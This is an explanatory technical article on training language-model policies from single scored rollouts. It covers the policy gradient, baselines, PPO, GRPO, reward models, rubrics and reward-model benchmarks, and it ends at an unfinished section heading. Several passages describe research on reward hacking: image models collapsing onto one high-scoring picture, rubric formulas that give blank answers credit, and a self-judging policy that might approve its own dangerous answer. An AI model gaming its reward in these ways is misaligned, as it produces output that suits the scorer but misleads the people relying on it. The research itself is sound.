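# Training a policy on single rollouts scored by a reward model or reward agent

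## How can one scored attempt tell a policy which way to change?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. Something scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it more helpful, better at mathematics, or able to work through long jobs with tools.

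Suppose a tenant asks a language model for a short email to the landlord about a broken heater. The model in training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over what to write or do next. One complete attempt at the task is a *rollout*. Here the rollout is the text of one email, but rollouts can also include tool calls and their results. A *scorer* gives the rollout a number, the *reward*. The scorer can be a person, a fixed program, a *reward model* (a network trained to rate outputs) or a *reward agent*, which takes actions such as running code or searching before scoring the rollout.

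Whether a reward of 0.6 is good depends on what the policy usually earns on the task. If its emails to landlords usually earn 0.3, then 0.6 is a good score, but if they usually earn 0.8, it is a poor one. The reward that the current policy can expect on a task is the task's *value*. The exact value is unknown during training, so training code subtracts a *baseline* from the reward, which is either an estimate of the value or a rougher substitute. The difference is the *advantage*. Its sign determines whether the rollout becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much.

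*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of behaviours, then trained a policy to maximise that model's output. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, after earlier work had tried it on narrower writing tasks such as summarising.

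### From a score to a direction

The direction of the change comes from the policy's own probabilities, because a score is only one number and a policy may have billions of parameters. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives this for the general case, and for a single task the derivation takes four lines.

Write $x$ for the task, $y$ for a rollout, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ produces that rollout, and $R(x,y)$ for its reward. Training aims to raise the expected reward:

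$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

The gradient of $J$ is the direction in parameter space along which expected reward rises fastest. A given email earns the same reward whatever the parameters of the policy that wrote it, so $\theta$ enters only through the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This sum runs over every possible email and is hopeless to compute. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, or in other words $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Putting that in gives the *policy gradient*:

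$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The sum is now an average over emails that the policy writes, so even one email gives an estimate of it. In a single rollout, the policy writes an email, and we find the direction in parameter space that would make that email more likely. We then move the parameters in that direction, in proportion to the reward. The estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong for any one email. Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

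The method changes little when rollouts are longer and use tools. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the policy's probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) and the environment's probability for each reply. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. Training code therefore needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens that the policy wrote, not a model of the search engine or the file system. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, in general, the theorem gives the gradient without differentiating through the situations that the policy encounters or the function that scores its actions. In this plain form, every token gets the same multiplier, whether or not it was useful.

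### The baseline

This example limits the policy to three emails because there are too many possible emails to list. Email A is a one-line complaint, B describes the fault politely, and C also gives the date the fault began and asks for a repair appointment. The policy writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The value of the task is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.46.

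The parameters here are three *logits*, one per email, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For this policy, the gradient of the log-probability is a vector with 1 for the sampled option and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (2020) uses this formula in its proofs. If the policy samples A, the gradient is (1, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). Multiplying it by A's reward of 0.2 gives the update to the logits, (0.10, −0.06, −0.04).

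With a step size of 1, this update raises the probability of A, the worst of the three emails, from 0.50 to about 0.54, only because A was sampled and its reward was above zero. If we subtract the value first, the multiplier becomes 0.2 − 0.46 = −0.26, the update becomes (−0.13, 0.078, 0.052), and A's probability falls to about 0.45.

| Email sampled | Probability | Reward | Logit update, no baseline | Logit update, baseline 0.46 |
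|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | (0.10, −0.06, −0.04) | (−0.13, 0.078, 0.052) |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | (−0.30, 0.42, −0.12) | (−0.07, 0.098, −0.028) |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | (−0.45, −0.27, 0.72) | (−0.22, −0.132, 0.352) |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.46 | (−0.13, 0.042, 0.088) | (−0.13, 0.042, 0.088) |

The bottom row is identical in both columns, and the general argument for this is short. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward changes the expected update by

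$$-b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to one, so subtracting the same baseline $b$ from every rollout's reward doesn't change the expected update. This argument requires factoring $b$ out of the sum over rollouts, so $b$ may depend on the task but not on the sampled rollout. If each rollout's baseline were its own reward, for example, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

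The baseline does change how much single updates vary around their average. In the three-email example, using the value as the baseline cuts the total variance of the update from about 0.22 to 0.03. But when the policy samples C, the update pushes B down by 0.132 even though B is better than average, because one rollout gives no information about the emails the policy did not write. Only averaging over many updates, or over the many tasks in a batch, can distinguish B from A.

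Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe the value as the baseline that minimises variance, which is nearly right. The baseline that exactly minimises it is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared length of its gradient (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020, *Beyond variance reduction*). For the three emails, that baseline is 0.57 and gives a variance of 0.02. The difference between the two baselines hardly matters in practice.

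Chung and colleagues also found that a baseline affects learning in ways other than through variance. They simulated a policy with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, which at first mostly chose the worst. They compared two baselines that give the updates the same variance, one set half a point below the minimum-variance baseline and the other half a point above it. Some of the 15 runs with the low baseline settled permanently on the option worth 0.7, while all 15 with the high baseline found the best option, though some took longer. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the policy repeats whatever it did first, whereas a high one makes most advantages negative, so the policy keeps trying alternatives. Even with the minimum-variance baseline, some runs failed to find the best option, but all runs found it when the baseline was the policy's value. In a simpler two-option problem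 with a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the wrong option, depending on the step size.

These experiments used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the update for the sampled option by its probability, which makes updates for rare options very large. Chung and colleagues saw qualitatively similar behaviour with the ordinary gradient, but their formal result about getting stuck does not cover it. In single-rollout training, a scorer that returns numbers between 0 and 1 still reinforces everything the policy does if there is no baseline.

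### Two brakes on the update

The policy gradient holds exactly only for rollouts that the current policy produced. Generating rollouts is slow, so training code often takes several optimiser steps on one batch, and after the first of them the policy is no longer the one that wrote the emails. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm on which most early RLHF work built, corrects for this with the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ between the new and the old probability, which implementations for language models compute token by token. PPO then maximises

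$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\operatorname{clip}$ holds the ratio between the two limits. Take email C, with an advantage of 0.44, and $\varepsilon=0.2$. The first step starts at $\rho=1$. Later steps can raise C's probability from 0.20 as far as 0.24, where $\rho$ reaches 1.2; beyond that the objective is flat, its gradient is zero, and C gets no further push from this batch. For A, with an advantage of −0.26, the push stops once the probability has dropped from 0.50 to 0.40. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If C has slipped to 0.15, the unclipped term applies and the full gradient pulls it back up. Many language-model runs take just one step per batch, as Lambert points out, and then the ratio stays at 1 and the clipping never operates.

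The other brake limits how far the policy drifts over the whole of training. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The objective becomes $\mathbb{E}\left[R\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training swaps the probabilities of A and C, from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Expected reward rises by 0.21 and the divergence is about 0.27. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is about 0.027, much smaller than the gain in reward, while at $\beta=1$ it is larger than the gain. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, and GRPO,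 a method explained below, adds it to the loss. Many developers drop the penalty when a program checks the answers; *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), for instance, sets $\beta$ to zero. There is more reason to keep it with a reward model, because the scores are least trustworthy on text unlike the reward model's training data.

### Differentiating through the scorer

A reward model is a neural network, so its score has a gradient with respect to its input. This gradient holds far more information than the score, because it gives a direction of improvement for every part of the input. Why does the policy gradient use only the score and not this gradient?

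When a policy generates text, the reward's gradient can't pass back through the sampled tokens. The policy's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, but the tokens drawn from them are discrete. With the same random draw, a tiny change in the parameters nearly always yields the same token, so the derivative of the text with respect to the parameters is zero. A slightly larger change can switch the token from "heater" to "boiler", with no intermediate values. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) therefore uses policy-gradient estimates for the sampled tokens when it trains a model's written reasoning. It also adds the reward's direct gradient, which is possible only because the same network computes the reward.

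One alternative is to replace each sampled token with a weighted blend of all tokens during training, which makes the whole chain differentiable. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) describes this method, called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, for agents that exchange messages. At test time the agents have to use real symbols again, and their behaviour can differ completely from what it was in training. A reward model would also have trouble scoring these blends, because it learned to score real text. A scorer that runs unit tests or searches the web has no usable gradient at all.

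An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over dozens of steps, and every number along the way varies smoothly with the model's parameters. If the reward model is also differentiable, the chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to the policy's parameters. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) do this in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* with a method called DRaFT. It generates an image in 50 steps, scores it, and carries the gradient of the score back through the steps into a small set of added weights. Going back through all 50 steps can make the gradient explode, and they got the best reward for a given amount of computation by going back through only the last step.

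An earlier method, ReFL, stops the denoising at a random late step, predicts the clean image in a single jump, scores that prediction, and sends the gradient back through that one step. The stopping point is typically within the last 10 steps of a 40-step schedule, according to *ImageReFL* (2025). ReFL is still in use, and *CRAFT* (2026) builds on it to teach a large image model to reproduce particular subjects.

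Here the derivative of the score gives the direction of change for each pixel. Subtracting a baseline would have no effect, since the derivative of a constant is zero. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised scores more than 200 times faster than a policy-gradient method for diffusion models, using 45 prompts naming common animals and a learned predictor of aesthetic quality as the reward. They also report that the methods they compared first improved the images and then collapsed into producing nearly the same high-scoring picture repeatedly. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists drawbacks of this approach that include a higher risk of exploiting the reward and the inability to use rule-based or yes-or-no rewards.

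Image researchers had another reason to use the scorer's gradient directly. As *OneReward* (2025) explains, the policy gradient needs the probability of a complete image, which is intractable for a diffusion model. Policy-gradient methods for images get around this by treating each denoising step as an action with its own probability. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts both families of methods into one framework and finds that they have problems at opposite ends of the denoising process. Estimates from the scorer's gradient have low variance, but they are severely biased at the early steps, where the image is still mostly noise, because the scorer receives only a rough guess at the final picture. Estimates from the score alone are unbiased throughout but get noisier towards the end. Language-model training has only score-based estimates, which is why so much of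 the research on it aims to reduce noise.

### Who scores, and what the score is compared with

The most common way to reduce that noise is to let the policy attempt each task several times. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the developer DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, samples $G$ rollouts of one task with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

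$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If the policy writes A, A, B and C for the tenant, the mean reward is 0.475, close to the true value of 0.46, and the advantages are about −0.93, −0.93, 0.42 and 1.44. GRPO then uses these advantages in the clipped PPO objective. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on tasks where the rewards hardly differ, so a variant called Dr. GRPO omits that step.

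Each rollout's own reward is part of the group mean, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the rollout. Lambert shows that without the division by the standard deviation, the result equals the advantage against the mean of the *other* rollouts, times $(G-1)/G$, so the expected update keeps its direction and only gets smaller. At $G=1$ that factor is zero, because the rollout is compared only with itself. Single-rollout training has to get its baseline from somewhere else, such as an average over the batch's other tasks, a running record of each task's rewards, or a *value model*, a second network that predicts the reward.

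Choosing whether a learned model or a program produces the reward is separate from choosing whether to subtract a group mean or something else from it, and all four combinations exist. The two choices can seem linked because GRPO, which subtracts the group mean, became popular on reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer.

| | Baseline from a group | Baseline from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
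| **Reward model scores** | GRPO with a reward model, which Lambert lists as a standard use | REINFORCE with an average of rewards; PPO with a value model |
| **Program scores** | GRPO on mathematics problems | Single-stream Policy Optimization, from Xu and Ding |

The top right cell is the oldest of the four for language models, since it includes RLHF with PPO. The simplest method in this cell, which Wolfe describes in *REINFORCE*, needs only one attempt per task. Its steps are to generate a completion for each prompt, score each one with a reward model, subtract the average reward over the batch or over training so far, multiply the results by the log-probabilities of the completions, and update the policy.

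The bottom right cell has drawn more of the recent work, partly for practical reasons. A group has to wait for its slowest rollout, which may take 40 tool calls when another takes only three. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on one rollout per problem, with a stored success estimate for each problem as the baseline, and beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points over five mathematics benchmarks. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports that one rollout per prompt with a batch-average baseline stays within 0.5 points of a group baseline under otherwise equal conditions. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, pair single rollouts with a value model and say the method was used in training GLM-5.2,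 an open model with 750 billion parameters.

The derivation of the policy gradient is the same whether $R$ comes from a unit test or a reward model, but the experiments don't cover both equally. Xu and Ding used only right-or-wrong rewards from a program. They note that a moving average would extend their baseline to graded scores, but they did not test this with a reward model. Their 3.4-point result is good evidence that a policy can learn without groups when the reward is correct, but much weaker evidence that it can learn from a scorer that gives one email 0.58 and another 0.63 and is sometimes wrong about which is better.

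## How does a reward model turn one rollout into a score?

Most people find it easier to say which of two emails they prefer than to score each one consistently. Two people may give the same email a six and an eight out of ten, and one of them may give it a seven the next day. Developers therefore collect choices between pairs of responses to the same task and train a network, the reward model, to give the chosen response the higher score. Once trained, the reward model can score a single response on its own.

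### Learning a score from choices

The link between choices and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, train their own reward models with it. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to task $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

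Training minimises the loss

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right),$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives email B a score of 0.4 and email C a score of 1.0, and a person chooses C. The model gave that choice a probability of 0.65, so the loss is 0.44. With a step size of 1, the gradient update raises C's score by 0.35 to 1.35 and lowers B's by the same amount to 0.05, which raises the probability of choosing C to 0.79. If the person had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.04 and each score would have moved by 0.65, because the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.35. In a real reward model, both scores come from the same weights, so the update also shifts the scores of similar emails, which is how the model can score a rollout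 that nobody has compared with anything.

When people disagree, the split in their votes determines the gap between the scores. If 70 out of 100 people prefer C to B, the average loss is lowest when C scores 0.85 more than B. The gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer one response, not how much better it is. A small improvement that everyone notices gets a larger gap than an important one that only experts notice.

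The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same task. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change that difference, so the zero point of each task's scores is arbitrary. This is a problem when the baseline is computed from other tasks' scores.

### A number, a critique or both

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by what they produce. A *scalar* model is a language model whose last layer, which normally predicts the next token, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. A *generative* model writes a critique in ordinary text, and a program extracts the score from it. A *semi-scalar* model writes a critique and then outputs a number from a separate layer.

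| Form | Output for the tenant's email | Effect of scoring the email again |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 1.35 | Same number |
| Semi-scalar | A critique, then 1.35 from a separate layer | New critique, nearly the same number |
| Generative | A critique that ends with "7 out of 10" | New critique, sometimes a different score |

The scalar form takes little compute because the model processes the email once and writes nothing. A critique may take hundreds of tokens, but developers can read it, and they can change the criteria by editing the prompt. An ordinary language model can also serve as a generative judge without further training. *RightDiff* (2026) describes such judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts because they follow no structured procedure.

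Liu and colleagues trained all three forms from the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, on comparable data. Averaged over four sets of benchmark questions, the scalar model was right 68.6% of the time, the semi-scalar model 68.7% and their generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, 69.9%. The differences on individual sets were much larger, so the right choice depends on the task. On questions with a correct answer, the scalar model scored 66.7% and DeepSeek-GRM 59.8%. On a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the scalar model scored 57.9% and DeepSeek-GRM 69.0%.

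### Scoring one response or comparing two

Reward models also differ in how many responses they take as input. A *pointwise* model gives each response its own score, while a *pairwise* model picks the better of two. Scalar models trained on pairs are normally pointwise in use, scoring each response separately.

Single-rollout training needs a score for one rollout on its own. A pointwise reward model provides this, but a pairwise model needs a second response for comparison. For example, *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents two models, RRM-7B and RRM-32B, that take exactly two responses and must pick one, with no ties. To score several rollouts, the method compares them in pairs and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings. Comparing every pair among 16 rollouts takes 120 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 15, but it finds a winner without rating the rest.

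The pairwise model can compare the policy's email with a reference answer, a good email written in advance. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or the share of wins over several judgments. This works best when the reference is about as good as the policy's own emails. If the policy loses almost every time, nearly all rewards are zero and contain little information. The order of the two emails can also affect the verdict. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, corrects for this by having generative models judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Doing the same in training would double the compute needed for scoring.

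### Training a model to write better critiques

A generative judge has to choose its own criteria, and Liu and colleagues first tested how much these matter. They had GPT-4o write criteria, which they call principles, for a set of difficult chat questions. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When they kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%. With the same filtered principles, Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 68.0%. These gains indicate how much good principles could help, but the filter relied on knowing the right answers, so a judge without them may not achieve the same gains.

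They then trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better principles, in two stages:

1. The model writes principles, a critique and scores from 1 to 10 for responses whose ranking is already known. The developers discard attempts with the wrong ranking, along with questions that the model always gets right, and fine-tune it on the rest. For some attempts the prompt names the best response, but the model then sometimes takes shortcuts in its critique.
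2. The model practises with GRPO, the group method. An attempt earns +1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. When the input holds only one response, the score has to equal the known score exactly.

This reward model is therefore trained by reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. Without the principles, the final model's average accuracy falls from 69.9% to 67.5%.

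A generative reward model's scores vary, so combining several judgments of a response can be more accurate than relying on one. Liu and colleagues sample up to 32 critiques of each response and add up their scores. They also train a second reward model, the *meta RM*, to rate the critiques, and count only the better half.

| Judgments per question | Average accuracy | With the meta RM |
|---|---|---|
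| 1, random sampling | 67.9% | |
| 8, random sampling | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32, random sampling | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| 1, most probable token at each step | 69.9% | |

Part of the voting gain from 67.9% to 71.0% only makes up for random sampling, which makes a single judgment worse. Compared with one judgment that takes the most probable token at each step, 32 votes gain 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the meta RM.

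Adding up scores also gives a finer scale. Two emails that usually get a 7 might total 221 and 229 over 32 judgments, and a policy can learn from that difference. But voting only removes errors that vary from one critique to the next. If every critique gives extra credit to long emails, their totals will still be too high.

These accuracies come from critiques that covered all the candidate responses together. In single-rollout training, the judge has to rate an email without others to compare it with, which is probably harder. Liu and colleagues also trained a second generative judge on the compatible part of DeepSeek-GRM's data. It averaged 67.8%, against 69.9% for DeepSeek-GRM, and they suggest that the gap may come from a lack of training in rating single responses.

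*Reward Reasoning Model* trains judges to write a long chain of reasoning before choosing between two responses. In training, a judge receives a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. The training data consist of about 420,000 pairs. A comparison model, trained on the same data, gives its verdict immediately. On RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, the reasoning model RRM-32B scored 91.2% and the immediate judge 90.4%. RRM-32B was ahead on the reasoning questions, 98.3% to 90.9%, but behind on the harder chat questions, 81.1% to 85.1%. Long reasoning helps to check a proof or a program, but there is little to work out when choosing the better of two friendly replies.

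Such training rewards only the final verdict. A careful critique and a careless one earn the same +1 if both end with the right choice, and every token in them gets the same advantage, much as in the simplest form of policy gradient. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of current practice, along with interference between subjects. Training a generative model only on mathematics lowered its accuracy on safety questions from 71.9% to 68.9%, and training only on code lowered it to 68.0%. RM-OPD instead trains one specialist judge each for mathematics, code and safety. A single student model then writes critiques, and the matching specialist's probabilities provide a signal for each token. The student's average score over eight benchmarks was about 5% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained on all three subjects at once.

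### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with a list of narrow ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, based on a reference answer to each question. The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, and each criterion is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall.

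One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. A judge model checks each criterion separately, giving 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. With weights $w_j$ and checks $c_j$, the reward is

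$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They word each pitfall so that an answer earns the credit by avoiding the mistake. Suppose one answer applies the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq, while another recommends 150 mEq with a warning but shows no calculation.

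| Criterion | Weight | Full 780 mEq | 150 mEq with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
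| **Reward** | | **0.38** | **0.62** |

The ranking is right, but the dangerous answer still gets 0.38. In a weighted sum, one fatal mistake can't cancel everything else unless the developers add a rule for it.

In another version, called implicit, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. The fixed weights are easier to inspect, but Gunjal and colleagues found them brittle and hard to tune. In one comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

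The method was tested by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The baseline was a judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The implicit version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well than using question-specific rubrics.

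A smaller experiment on HealthBench helps to show where the gain comes from:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer gives nearly two thirds of the total improvement. A rubric written without a reference does about as well, and using both adds roughly four more points. So when a task has a good reference answer, most of the improvement comes from the reference, and the rubric adds a smaller but useful gain.

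GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained policies on HealthBench, so some of the gain there could come from answers that suit this judge. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because whether a multiple-choice answer is correct doesn't depend on the grader. Each rubric score depends on only one rollout, so the scoring would work unchanged without groups, but Gunjal and colleagues tested it only with groups of 16.

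*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how the treatment of mistakes changes the score. HealthBench subtracts points for a mistake and divides the total by the positive points alone. The paper also uses a flipped version that awards the points when the mistake is absent and includes them in the total. Take a rubric with 10 positive points and one mistake worth 4, and an answer that earns 6 of the positive points:

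| Answer | HealthBench's own formula | Flipped formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points, makes the mistake | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 6 points, avoids the mistake | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Blank page | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Under the flipped formula, a blank answer scores 0.29 because it avoids the mistakes. The pitfall criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* have the same effect when they only require the answer to avoid something. A baseline can remove the constant bonus, but the flipped formula also reduces the penalty for the mistake from 0.40 to 0.29.

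A rubric that mostly rewards the presence of content encourages a policy to keep adding content. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with its own rubrics, in which 90.2% of the criteria reward the presence of some content and 8.6% reward its absence. It then repeated the analysis with HealthBench's rubrics, where the shares are 76.1% and 22.5%. The same patterns appeared but were weaker, which the study describes as consistent with HealthBench's better balance.

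### A policy that scores itself

DeepSeek no longer trains a separate scalar reward model, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks with checkable answers, it uses rules and test cases. For other tasks, it prepares data with rubrics and has a generative reward model assess the rollouts. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves it at both writing answers and assessing them.

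According to the report, this makes the scoring very robust and requires only a small set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning when it judges. DeepSeek's description doesn't support this with a measurement of the judge's accuracy or a comparison with a separate reward model. There is also a risk that a network that hasn't learned a dose is dangerous will recommend it as the policy and then score that answer highly as the judge.

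DeepSeek-V4's reinforcement learning stage used GRPO, which compares several rollouts of each task, so it is not an example of single-rollout training. Comparing rollouts may matter more than usual when the judge keeps changing. If an update makes the judge stricter, the same judge still scores every rollout in a group, so the group's average falls along with the individual scores. A baseline stored from earlier updates would be too high, and good rollouts would look bad until it adjusted.

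DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning in this way and then combined them by *on-policy distillation*, the technique that Su and colleagues use for their judges. The final model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token, so this stage needs no reward.

The report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), introduces no new training algorithm. It attributes essentially all of the improvement to a larger and more varied set of tasks and environments whose results are easier to verify. DeepSeek has therefore recently focused largely on extending checkable rewards to more tasks.

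### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for reward models mostly test whether the model scores the better response higher. RewardBench measures how often this happens on pairs of responses from chat, safety and reasoning tasks. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a model does well on RM-Bench only if it rewards substance over polish. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes two more benchmarks. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of responses written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PPE Correctness has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and tests whether a reward model can find the correct ones.

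Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 because leading models had become too good at the original, and scores on it are about 20 points lower. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users and previously unpublished. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are two responses. The six subjects are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Ties questions, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", have several correct answers. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between correct and wrong answers than among the correct ones.

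*Skill-RM* (2026) collects results for several trained reward models on three of these benchmarks:

| Reward model | Form | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RationaleRM-Qwen3-30B-A3B | Generative | not given | 87.1 | 82.0 |
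| RRM-32B | Generative | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | Generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters has the best results here on two of the three benchmarks, ahead of generative models about four times its size. Malik and colleagues report that it scores 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge without special training, scored 79.5% overall but did better than the scalar model at mathematics, with 89.8% against 77.6%. The general-purpose models in their table date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

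Reward models also rank differently on different benchmarks. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports that an older scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scores 94.3% on RewardBench, three points more than RRM-32B. But when the two had to pick a correct answer from 32 candidates on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, the scalar model succeeded 55.8% of the time and RRM-32B 77.4%. Malik and colleagues also found that the reward model with the highest benchmark score is not always the best one to train with.

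Nearly all of these benchmarks compare responses to the same task, and even the ties questions measure gaps within one task. A reward model could therefore add 5 points to every poem's score and subtract 5 from every email's without changing its accuracy on RewardBench. Those shifts matter in single-rollout training, which has no group of responses to the same task. It may have to compare the score of an email to a landlord with a baseline built from the scores of poems and tax questions.

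## What can replace a group of rollouts as the point of comparison?

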